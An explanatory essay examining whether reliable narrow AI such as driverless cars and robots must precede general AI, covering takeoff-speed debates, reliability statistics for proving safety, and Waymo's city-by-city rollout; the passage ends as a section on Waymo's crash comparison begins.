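# Must narrow AI be made reliable before general AI matters? Driverless cars, robots and the speed of AI takeoff

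## The claim that narrow AI must be made reliable first

Driverless cars come up often in arguments about how soon to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do. Most adults can learn to drive, and engineers have worked on self-driving cars since the 1980s, yet most people still cannot hail one. *If AGI is imminent, why can’t I hail a robotaxi?* (Bouchard, 2023) presents the usual puzzle, which is that driving looks like a narrow task that needs far less than general intelligence, so machines should have mastered it early. Some people go further and argue that general AI will arrive, or make much difference, only after years of engineering have made cars and industrial robots dependable and cheap.

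Driverless cars have advanced since 2019. That year, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that every autonomous car on public roads still had a person on board for safety, and that Waymo let only 400 pre-approved people try its taxis in Phoenix. By September 2026, Waymo had opened its service in 14 US cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Its cars gave about 357,000 rides a week in California that month (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). These cars work without a driver only in particular places, and no company has yet built a Level 5 car, one that can go wherever and whenever a human driver could.

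### Terms

*Narrow AI* is AI built for one kind of task, such as driving or sorting parcels. *General AI*, or AGI, can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, including any job a person can do remotely. Definitions of AGI vary. *AGI*, an overview by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the common version as human-level ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. It also quotes a 1997 definition that covers “essentially any phase of industrial or military operations” where people would otherwise have to think. A system that did every desk job in a logistics firm might meet the cognitive definition but fail the 1997 one, because it could not run the warehouse. The term AGI caught on after 2002, when, according to *agi (disambiguation)*, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg adopted it to distinguish their work from narrow AI research.

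*Reliable deployment* is use in ordinary conditions, without constant human supervision, at a failure rate and cost that customers and regulators accept. Whether Waymo already qualifies is open to dispute, because its cars sometimes rely on remote human guidance. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, points out that “self-driving car” once meant a family car with no driver, aboard or remote, and now means a taxi service. He has a separate grade, “hemming and hawing”, for technologies that everyone thinks have arrived but that still depend on undisclosed human help.

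*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or sharply speeds up economic growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains the usual test for a slow takeoff, which comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it ever doubles in a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double. Christiano expected self-driving cars long before superintelligence, while his opponent Eliezer Yudkowsky thought regulators might keep them off the market until it no longer mattered.

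*Moravec's paradox* is the observation that perception and movement are easy for people but hard for machines, while the reverse is true of much abstract reasoning. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that evolution explains this, because animals have had something like a billion years to perfect seeing and moving, while humans have had perhaps less than 100,000 to practise abstract thought. Anyone who accepts this explanation should expect robots to lag behind reasoning systems, and should read less into the fact that they do.

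The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), that nobody has tested the paradox. He argues that researchers lose interest in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and in tasks that are too hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they will fit Moravec's pattern whatever is true of tasks in general. Narayanan adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed it around 2012. His criticism removes one reason to assume that robots, which are behind now, will stay behind.

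### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Demonstrations come long before dependable products.
2. Closing that gap takes years, and each field has to do the work for itself.
3. General ability does not remove that work.
4. Therefore general AI arrives, or matters, only after the work is done.

Driverless cars are good evidence for the first premise. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. It took another twenty years for the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government contest, to make such cars look practical, and Brooks first rode in a Google prototype in 2012. In 2026, a Waymo in San Francisco dropped him off somewhere other than his house, even though he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. Andrej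 Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he had a perfect demonstration ride with Waymo in about 2014 and thought the product was very close. Brooks makes the same complaint about robots in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (2025). He calls this a golden age for putting robots to work, with cheap cameras from smartphones and motors from electric scooters, but warns in the subtitle that demo videos are not sufficient.

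In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect the gap to take years to close. They compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Car developers also learn from practice. Better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data for improving the software. But a car's mistakes can kill people, so developers can enlarge each round of practice only modestly, and the process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other sectors to need their own feedback loops, because organisations leave much of what they know unwritten and may not want to share their data with AI companies.

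Some fields have moved much faster. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), a published conversation, the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun recalls that developers put convolutional networks, a design good at recognising images, to wide use within months of their success in 2013. Within a few years, carmakers were using them in automatic emergency brakes, which LeCun credits with a 40 percent reduction in frontal collisions. Unlike a robotaxi, a car with emergency braking still has a human driver in charge. The second premise therefore looks strong for machines that must act alone where errors have serious consequences, and much weaker elsewhere.

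The third premise has the least evidence. The long delays that supporters cite all come from narrow systems, and nobody has yet seen a general AI try to learn a trade from scratch. Supporters who expect it to face the same delays are extrapolating, perhaps soundly, from machines that lacked that ability.

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because it could be about when general AI arrives or about when it matters. The premises are about products, so they don't establish when a laboratory will build a general AI. A conclusion about arrival needs a further premise, either that general AI consists of reliable narrow systems or that the lack of such systems shows how far away it is. A conclusion about mattering needs a different premise, that general AI can have large effects only through the slow kind of deployment. "Must come first" can therefore mean a technical requirement, a piece of evidence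 or an economic bottleneck, and an objection to one of these may not affect the others.

### The technical reading: narrow systems as building blocks

The technical reading of the claim is that engineers need dependable narrow systems as parts before they can assemble a general one. LeCun comes closest to this view. He argues that a machine needs a “world model” before it can plan as people and animals do, meaning a learned model that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. Moravec similarly thought that reasoning works only because much older knowledge about sensing and moving supports it. Narayanan has doubts about Moravec's paradox, but he speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without that foundation.

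None of this is a reason to make driverless cars reliable first. A laboratory could build the world model LeCun wants by training on video, even if no dependable driverless taxi or parcel-sorting robot were in service. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of progress as a “ladder of generality” does not provide a reason either. Each rung depends on those below it, but the rungs are methods such as machine learning, not finished applications.

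Several readers of Brooks's 2019 post thought a fully autonomous car would itself need something close to AGI. If they are right, narrow engineering can never produce such a car, and the order the argument proposes is impossible. Brooks said he was not sure whether Level 5 needs full AGI, and that his argument did not depend on the answer.

A general AI whose developers had no reliable driving or robotic components to draw on would refute the technical reading. Large language models are already a partial example, since they handle a very wide range of tasks and learned mostly from text. LeCun replies that they still do not understand the physical world. He may be right, but that is an argument for a different research programme, not for more reliable parcel sorters. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra rejects the technical reading. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, her 2025 debate with Narayanan,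 she worries that companies will reach a flexible, robust general system almost entirely through simulated environments and internal use.

### The evidential reading: driving as a test

The evidential reading treats driving as a test that a general AI would have to pass, and makes no claim about how anyone will build one. Brooks put the argument most plainly in 2019. An AI with human-level abilities could drive a car, so if driving is decades away, as one leading developer then estimated, general AI must be at least as far off. LeCun still argues this way. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* describes a 2026 conference where he offered the absence of Level 5 cars and domestic robots as proof that language models will not lead to real intelligence.

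Brooks's inference is valid as a claim about what AI is able to do, provided that "general" includes driving. It does not apply to whether driverless cars are in use. A capable car may be absent from the streets because a regulator has refused a permit or because rides cost too much, and neither limits what AI can do. The inference also does not establish how long the interval between the two achievements must be. It could be zero, if the first AI able to drive reliably were a general AI.

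Bouchard's version is about probabilities. If AGI were coming by 2030 or 2035, what were the odds that Level 5 would still be unsolved in 2023? Bayes' rule shows what the answer is worth:

odds of early AGI, given no Level 5 = prior odds of early AGI × P(no Level 5 if AGI is early) / P(no Level 5 if AGI is late)

The absence of driverless cars lowers the odds only to the extent that the fraction is below 1. Anything that would have delayed the cars in either case moves the fraction closer to 1 and weakens the evidence.

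Bouchard listed six ways in which the inference might fail. Bouchard found it most plausible that a car has to carry its own computer, which limits the size of the model it can run, while a language model runs in a data centre. Bouchard also thought it highly plausible that driving is closer to general intelligence than it looks, and gave some weight to the possibility that AI is improving too steeply for the interval to be long, and to the fact that cars cannot safely learn by trial and error. A shortage of training data seemed unlikely, given how much Tesla collects. Bouchard dismissed the last suggestion, that robotics might prove too hard or too unimportant for an otherwise transformative AI, as special pleading. It should be taken more seriously, because an AI that did all remote work and no physical work would satisfy the usual cognitive definitions of AGI and would transform many jobs.

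The AI researcher Steven Byrnes objected on different grounds. Bouchard's post came twelve years before the end of 2035, and twelve years before the post, neural networks were a minor area of AI research. Byrnes argued that an approach could grow from almost nothing in that time, so the state of driving in 2023 was poor evidence about 2035. He said he was arguing against confident scepticism, not forecasting AGI by then. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *If AGI is imminent, why can’t I hail a robotaxi?* saw no reason to think AGI imminent but also rejected the inference, arguing that robotaxis already ran in San Francisco, Phoenix and six Chinese cities and that the barriers to more of them were political and regulatory.

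The evidential reading would be weaker if a system did most remote work competently before Level 5 cars existed, because driving would then have failed as a test. It would also be weaker if there were good evidence that cars were late for reasons specific to cars, such as onboard computing or the consequences of a crash.

### The economic reading: general ability without much effect

On the economic reading, a general AI built tomorrow would hardly change the economy until firms had done the work of deploying it. Narayanan and Kapoor, the main defenders of this reading, separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, and both from the slower process in which people and firms change how they work. They compare AI to electric power, which did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station because the gains came only when owners redesigned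 their factories around it. Brooks agrees with them about the pace, and estimates that a technology needs more than 50 years of continuous use at scale to reshape the world economy.

Kapoor and Narayanan go further in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), arguing that AI capabilities may be general but people will have to make them useful largely one domain at a time. They also examine OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In their view, this definition describes the state of the world rather than a property of a system, because it depends on what people allow the system to do. They have a point, and it shows how much the argument can depend on the definition of AGI. If AGI means AI that has already taken over most work, it arrives only after deployment by definition, whereas under the cognitive definition, the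 claim that AGI arrives only after deployment is a forecast that could be wrong.

Narayanan has told Cotra what would change his mind. Substantial carry-over from training on games to open-ended tasks or truly convincing simulations would count against his view, since either would let a system learn without years of serious mistakes in the field. Cotra asked about an agent that a small team had made reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, though it was too slow and expensive to sell. He said that would be “super convincing”, because he does not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. Records from inside AI companies showing that AI systems led teams and moved large sums of money would also shift his view substantially. Outsiders could in principle check all of this evidence well before any change appeared in national statistics.

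*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) rejects the economic reading, arguing that superintelligent AI would bring changes too large for the comparison with ordinary technologies. Cotra objects more specifically that the most cautious hospitals and law firms may well determine when AI takes over the last human job, but not where the first explosive consequences appear. She is most concerned that companies will use AI almost exclusively for AI research, so that the outside world sees little until late. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI able to improve itself without limit might cause some sudden effects even if it spread slowly through the wider world, though they doubt that this will happen. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether AI research resembles driving. An AI that runs experiments inside a company needs no permit for public roads, and most of its failed attempts waste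 computing time rather than kill people.

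## Why rare failures take years to find and remove

A driverless car that fails once in a thousand trips will look perfect in almost every demonstration. Engineers can fix a fault only after they have seen it or thought of it, and as failures become rarer, each new one takes more driving to find. Showing that the repaired car is safe enough takes still more driving. This need for more and more driving is the best support for the premise that getting from a demonstration to a dependable product takes years, though it applies fully only where testers have to wait for failures to happen on real roads.

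### Average and worst-case performance

Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, asked why deep learning had advanced so fast in language and images while self-driving cars seemed stuck. Vance answered that researchers score most models on their average performance, whereas a self-driving car has to match human drivers' worst-case performance. On MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits, the best models get about 99.9% right. The test has only 10,000 images, a few of them ambiguous, so it cannot measure much higher reliability. Redwood Research, which was working specifically on worst-case behaviour, had reached about 99.997% with text-generating models.

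People who work on reliability count in nines, so 99% success is two nines and 99.9% is three. US drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Vance assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, which gives one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions, or ten nines. Redwood's models failed roughly 300,000 times as often as that.

Vance offered these figures as rough estimates. One reader of *Humans are very reliable agents* pointed out that a driver makes far more than 100 decisions a mile and can correct most of the bad ones with the next decision. Someone who drifts out of a lane and steers back has made a mistake, but nobody dies. Another reader gave part of the credit to the engineers who design roads and vehicles so that mistakes do less harm. The ten nines are therefore a poor measure of how often a person's individual judgements are right. Neither objection changes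 the rate of deaths per mile, which is the rate a driverless car has to match.

### How many miles prove a failure rate

Let *r* be the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile. Suppose that it is the same for every mile and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is then

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

Testers who want to claim, with confidence *C*, that the true rate is below *r* need a test that a fleet with rate *r* would be unlikely to pass. Its chance of passing should be no more than 1 − C. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for *n* gives the distance:

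n = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95% confidence the top of the fraction is almost exactly 3, so the fleet has to drive about three times the average distance between failures without a failure. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes *n* about 275 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculates that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. When the report came out, Google's whole test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

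A good fleet can easily fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one twice as safe has a 22% chance. If one death occurs, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

Proving that the cars are better than people is much harder. If people's fatality rate is r₀ and the cars' true rate is r₁, the distance needed is roughly

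n = r₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r₁))²

The number 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For cars that are 20% safer than people, Kalra and Paddock calculated that the test would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for their fleet of 100. For cars that are 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so a small difference takes far more miles to detect. They concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving alone.

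Fleets have grown enormously since 2016. Waymo had driven about 171 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). A commercial fleet can now feasibly drive the 275 million miles, but 11 billion would still take decades at that pace. But most of these miles come from cars already carrying the public, and a regulator would like an answer earlier. A contributor to a safety mailing list drew this distinction in a December 2025 exchange, in a message that Les replied to in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, by comparing cars with airliners. US regulators can see in hindsight that most large airliners have had few accidents, but when they certify a new type they have to judge whether it will be one of the rare bad ones.

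The human benchmark can also change. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock warned that it might keep falling. But it was no lower in 2025, at an estimated 1.10, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it fell to 1.02, from 1.05 a year earlier, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. At 1.02, the distance that must be driven without a death rises to about 294 million miles.

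### How errors add up over many steps

Many jobs consist of a long series of steps, and a system that gets almost every step right can still fail at most of these jobs. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one mistake anywhere ruins the job, the chance of completing a job with *k* steps is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
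|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, allows a job about ten times as long at the same overall success rate. So a robot that grasps objects correctly 99% of the time may do well in a short laboratory demonstration but still be useless for an unattended shift.

The table assumes the system never recovers from a mistake. Suppose instead it notices and repairs nine out of ten. A 1% error rate per step then has the same effect as a 0.1% rate without repairs, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, even though the system makes mistakes just as often.

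### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

A long test may still miss many kinds of failure. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a way to judge how many of the coming failures will be new. Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles, its engineers have sorted every failure by type, and 40 types have occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next mile brings a new type is the number of these single occurrences divided by the number of miles:

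40 / 10,000,000 = 1 / 250,000

The engineers should expect a new type of failure about every 250,000 miles. If the 10 million miles were shuffled, the last mile would reveal a new type only if it were one of the 40 containing a type of failure that occurred just once. Any other type would already have appeared in an earlier mile. The chance that the last mile reveals a new type is therefore 40 in 10 million, or 1 in 250,000.

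Software testers use the same method. *STADS* (2018) describes a program that had received 63.6 million automatically generated inputs in twelve hours. Of the paths these inputs followed through the code, 447 were followed only once. The chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore about 7 in a million.

How much engineers gain from a long test depends on how many types of failure there are. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. The first car has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, engineers have seen each one about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. The second car has 100,000 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The same test uncovers only 1% of them, and fixing all of those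 increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

Engineers could use the Good-Turing estimate to tell these two cars apart, which they could not do from the overall failure rate before repairs. The first car's engineers would probably have found no failure type that had occurred exactly once, so they would expect few new types. The second car's engineers would have found about 990 such types, and would correctly expect another new type after about 1.01 million miles.

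Koopman suspects that cars on real roads are more like the second car, though he put a question mark beside that suggestion in 2018. A power cut across San Francisco in December 2025 fits it. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by then, yet the power cut left hundreds of its cars stalled in the streets, as *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* recounts. These failures also broke the assumption that failures are independent, because they had a single cause.

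The estimate depends on how engineers divide failures into types. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign and a construction worker holding up a stop sign on a pole. The two scenes look much alike, but the car should drive on from the first once the way is clear and wait at the second until the worker turns the sign. Engineers who file both under "person beside stop sign" will count fewer types and be too optimistic about the failures that remain.

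*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the method to situations that a system has encountered too rarely to learn from. In recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors, Pal and colleagues found that when they divided situations finely, about 95% of expected use fell into those with fewer than five examples. They obtained the same figure from 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, but so few admissions spread over so many diagnoses were bound to give a high figure. In another set of sensor recordings, they turned 14 activities into 78 situations by also noting the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. Their percentages therefore can't be applied to driving, but they show that the same data can look ample or thin depending on the categories.

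After finding a failure, engineers must still fix it and confirm that the fix worked. Koopman reports that retraining a car on a known problem does not always fix it, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns camera images into driving decisions. Such networks take less engineering to build, but it may be hard to work out which new examples will correct a particular error. Confirming a fix is also slow. If a failure occurs once in 100 million miles, the zero-failure formula shows that engineers relying on road driving alone need about 300 million miles without it to be 95% confident that they have made it any rarer.

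### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy called this a "march of nines" in his 2025 interview with Patel, and said that every nine takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has only the first nine. He thought his team had gone through two or three nines in the five years he led Tesla's self-driving work. Vance had similarly written in 2022 that each extra nine typically takes another unit of engineering effort.

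If Karpathy is right, each added nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. That would be fast progress, because each nine makes failures ten times rarer, so a fleet of fixed size has to drive ten times as far to encounter the same number of them. The work per nine can stay constant only if developers keep getting more from each year of work, for instance with bigger fleets or better simulators.

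No mathematical result guarantees that each nine takes equal work. In Koopman's example, a billion miles of testing could add several nines to the first car's reliability but almost nothing to the second's. Equal work per nine lies between these extremes, and where a real system falls depends on how its failures are distributed. Karpathy was unsure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three, and he did not specify whether he was counting successful miles, trips or decisions, so a forecast based on his remark is just as vague. At two or three nines every five years, five more would take about eight to thirteen years if the methods stayed the same.

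Patel doubted that the methods would stay the same. He suggested that a large part of those years went into giving cars robust perception and some common sense, which developers now get from large pretrained models. Karpathy was not sure how much of this the models provide, because they still make mistakes and have gaps. If Patel is right, later projects could start with several more nines of reliability, but the remaining nines might still take a long time to reach.

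### Ways to need less testing

Testers can shorten the test by counting injuries or crashes, which are more common than road deaths. Americans reported 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. At those rates, the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculate cars must drive without a failure drops from 275 million miles for deaths to 3.9 million for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. Showing a crash rate 20% below that of human drivers takes 65 million miles, which a large robotaxi fleet can now drive in months.

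Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, argued for counting crashes because driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep many crashes from becoming fatal. This is a good reason to expect some link between crashes and deaths, but the link may be weaker than it is for human drivers. A computer driver might have far fewer minor collisions than a person and still, on rare occasions, do something disastrous that no person would. Crash counts are therefore good evidence about ordinary driving but weaker evidence about rare disasters.

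Simulation helps in a different way, by making rare dangerous events more frequent. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the certification company DNV, describes one car following another. Almost nothing happens at most distances and speeds, so nearly all random tests cover safe cases. Suppose the leading car brakes dangerously hard in one encounter out of 10,000. A simulator can make it do so in half of all encounters, and analysts can then count each resulting collision as 1/5,000 of a collision. They get a usable estimate of the collision rate from far fewer runs, provided they know how often drivers really brake like that and the simulated cars behave like real ones.

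Simulation is much less help with surprises. Koopman said in 2018 that it "only tests things you have thought of", and he said the same of closed test tracks. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) accepts that working through a growing catalogue of scenarios could in principle replace much of the driving. But if dangerous situations are sufficiently numerous and individually rare, developers may not be able to afford to find enough of them, even if the car handles every known one correctly. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) reviews methods that combine road miles with evidence from design and earlier testing. These methods may reduce the miles required while guarding against optimism.

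A car can also get through situations it does not understand by slowing down, stopping, or handing the decision to a remote human assistant. Koopman considers these assistants essential for robotaxis outside tightly limited conditions. But the software has to detect that it needs help, and machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations it has not learned. The assistant may then need tens of seconds to understand the scene, and can get it wrong. A reader of Vance's post guessed that existing networks could reach six or seven nines on handwritten digits by declining to answer the most confusing 0.2%. Another reader accepted this for digits but expected each harder task to need a lot of engineering.

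Engineers can sometimes avoid trusting the learned part. Koopman's 2018 slides describe a pair of programs, a "doer" that drives and a much simpler "checker" that steps in when the doer is about to leave a region known to be safe. Only the checker needs to be highly reliable, and because it is conventional software, engineers can verify it by established methods. The design's weak point is perception, because the checker cannot respond to a pedestrian it does not detect.

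A system can be much less reliable on its own when people or software can check the whole result before anyone uses it. If a system succeeds 90% of the time and gets three independent attempts, with a perfect check after each, it fails all three only once in a thousand jobs. This raises the success rate from 90% to 99.9% without any improvement to the system itself. Computer-checked mathematics comes close to this ideal, as does some programming with thorough tests, although attempts by the same model often share the same mistakes. A car braking for a child gets only one attempt, so far more of its reliability has to be built in before it is used.

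### New software and new cities

All of these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but developers update the software and companies expand into new places. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation* gives both as reasons why the failure rate may not be constant and the miles may not be independent. Insurers have the same difficulty, because they have to set a price before a fleet has any record in a city.

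Jang studied the insurers' problem using 648 reported Waymo crashes, of every severity, over an estimated 116 million miles in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The method gives each city's own record a weight between 0 and 1, which grows with the miles driven there, and gives the rest of the weight to the average of all four cities. The weight was 0.46 for Phoenix, with about 47 million miles, and 0.12 for Austin, with 7 million. Austin's own rate was about 10 crashes per million miles, but because that rate had so little weight, the blended estimate was about 6, close to the overall average. Even for Phoenix, more than half of the weight went to the four-city average. Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so a city's own record of deaths would get even less weight.

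Forecasts for a new city were extremely uncertain. Before any local driving, Jang's 95% range was 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles in Denver and 0.05 to 11.3 in Miami. The middle estimates, all near 1, look too low, since all four existing cities had rates of 2.9 or more. The width of the ranges is more useful, because it reflects how a car's operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and places in which it is approved to work) affects how well its past record predicts future crashes.

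Jang models each software release as an abrupt change in risk. In this model, crash rates differed more between releases than between cities. They typically differed by a factor of about 2.8 between releases, and by a factor of about 1.5 between cities after adjusting for measured conditions such as rain and junction density. Both estimates are uncertain because they come from only three releases and four cities.

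Miles driven before a software update can still count as evidence of safety after it. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles without a death, and regulators decide that those miles count half as much after an update. The fleet then has the equivalent of 100 million miles and needs another 175 million without a death to reach the 95% standard. How much the old miles should count depends on how much the update changed, which is harder to judge when retraining one large network could alter its behaviour anywhere. For new cities, Jang tried to estimate how much miles driven elsewhere should count, based on how similar the cities were in their streets, population and past crashes. Four cities were too few to show whether this improved the forecasts, and simulations suggested that it would take about twelve.

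## Driverless cars from first tests to public service

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. In 2015, one of its cars took Steve Mahan, who is blind, through Austin with nobody else on board, the first such trip on public roads. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In December 2018, Waymo began charging for rides in the suburbs of Phoenix, but it kept an employee behind the wheel. It opened rides with nobody in the driver's seat to the general public in October 2020.

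| Milestone | Date | Years since 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| First ride on public roads with no driver | 2015 | 6 |
| First paid rides, with an employee at the wheel | 2018 | 9 |
| Driverless rides open to the public in Phoenix | 2020 | 11 |
| San Francisco added | 2022 | 13 |
| Los Angeles added | 2023 | 14 |
| Ten metropolitan areas | February 2026 | 17 |
| 14 cities | September 2026 | 17 |

Robotaxis opened to the public in one city five years after Mahan's ride. Waymo took more than five years after that to reach ten cities, a total it announced in *Ready to Ride* (2026).

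Most of the growth came late. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites company figures of 74,000 miles for Waymo's driverless cars in 2020 and about 39 million in 2024. *From the road* (Waymo, 2026) reports that they were driving more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026, or the 2020 distance about every three hours. Waymo took two years to add a second city, but it opened four on one day in February 2026 and three more on one day that September. This history supports the premise that a product comes long after the demonstration, but it also shows that the slow growth of the early years did not predict the later pace.

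Waymo's main American rival, General Motors' Cruise, started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide that month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. A fatal crash had also set back Uber's programme in 2018, when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver on board. In both cases, a single crash affected the programme's future more than its average safety record did.

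### What opening a city requires

Waymo opens a city in stages. Employees first drive the streets to build a detailed map. The software then drives with a trained employee ready to take over, while engineers check how it handles local roads. Once the engineers are satisfied, the employee leaves the driver's seat, but only staff may ride. Waymo next invites people from a waiting list, and finally lets anyone with the app order a car. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) also describes months of preparation that included teaching local emergency crews how to deal with the company's cars.

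The later stages can go quickly. In Denver, San Diego and Tampa, Waymo went from staff-only rides to its first public riders in less than two months, according to Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities*. Opening to everyone can take longer. Waymo invited its first riders in Dallas and Houston in February 2026 and dropped the waiting lists in August. By then it had carried nearly 150,000 people in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston.

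Waymo opens service in part of a city and expands it later. In September 2026, its service area in Nashville was about 50 square miles. A month later, the company added nearly 250 square miles across Nashville and four other places within a week, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Freeway rides come later still. When Waymo opened Dallas to everyone, it had not yet begun driverless freeway tests there, which it described as the final step before offering freeway rides.

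Permits can also determine how quickly driverless services expand. In California, a company needs one permit from the DMV to run cars without drivers and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. In August 2026 the commission let Waymo expand in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter San Diego and Sacramento, according to *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Waymo began carrying public riders in San Diego the next month.

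Researchers are trying to reduce the amount of local driving needed for each new city. Developers commonly train driving software to imitate people, but software trained in one city may do badly in another, so they usually record human drivers in the new city and train on those recordings. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tested a method called NOMAD that needs only a lane-level map and basic facts such as speed limits and traffic density.

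NOMAD starts with software that has learned to imitate drivers in one city, say Boston. The researchers use a map of Singapore to build a simulator and fill it with cars, all controlled by copies of this software. Each car gains 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. The copies improve by trial and error, with a penalty for driving too differently from the Boston software. Without that penalty and the Boston training, the cars still learned to reach their destinations, but they moved less like human drivers.

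The unmodified Boston software reached its destination in 42% of nine-second test scenes in Singapore. Software trained to imitate 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore succeeded in 55%, and versions trained with NOMAD succeeded in 87% to 94%. Much of the gain came from staying on the road. The Boston software left the road in 36% of scenes, partly because traffic in Singapore drives on the left, and training with NOMAD cut this to 0.9%. Adding the Singapore recordings to NOMAD's training improved the results only modestly, which suggests that the software could learn most of what it needed from the map.

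These tests left out much of what makes real driving hard. The simulator gave the software the positions of nearby vehicles and lane edges, so it never had to recognise them with a camera. NOMAD still collided in about 0.7% of scenes, which at nine seconds a scene is roughly one collision every 20 minutes. Wang and colleagues, whose lead author has a grant from Waymo, present NOMAD as a cheap way to adapt software and say that any real use would need further validation. NOMAD could help software learn a city faster, but it would not shorten the work of establishing that the software is safe there.

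### How Waymo's crash record compares with human drivers

Waymo regularly publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers. The June 2026 edition covers 271.3 million rider-only miles (those with no human driver in the vehicle) in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every qualifying crash, regardless of who was at fault.

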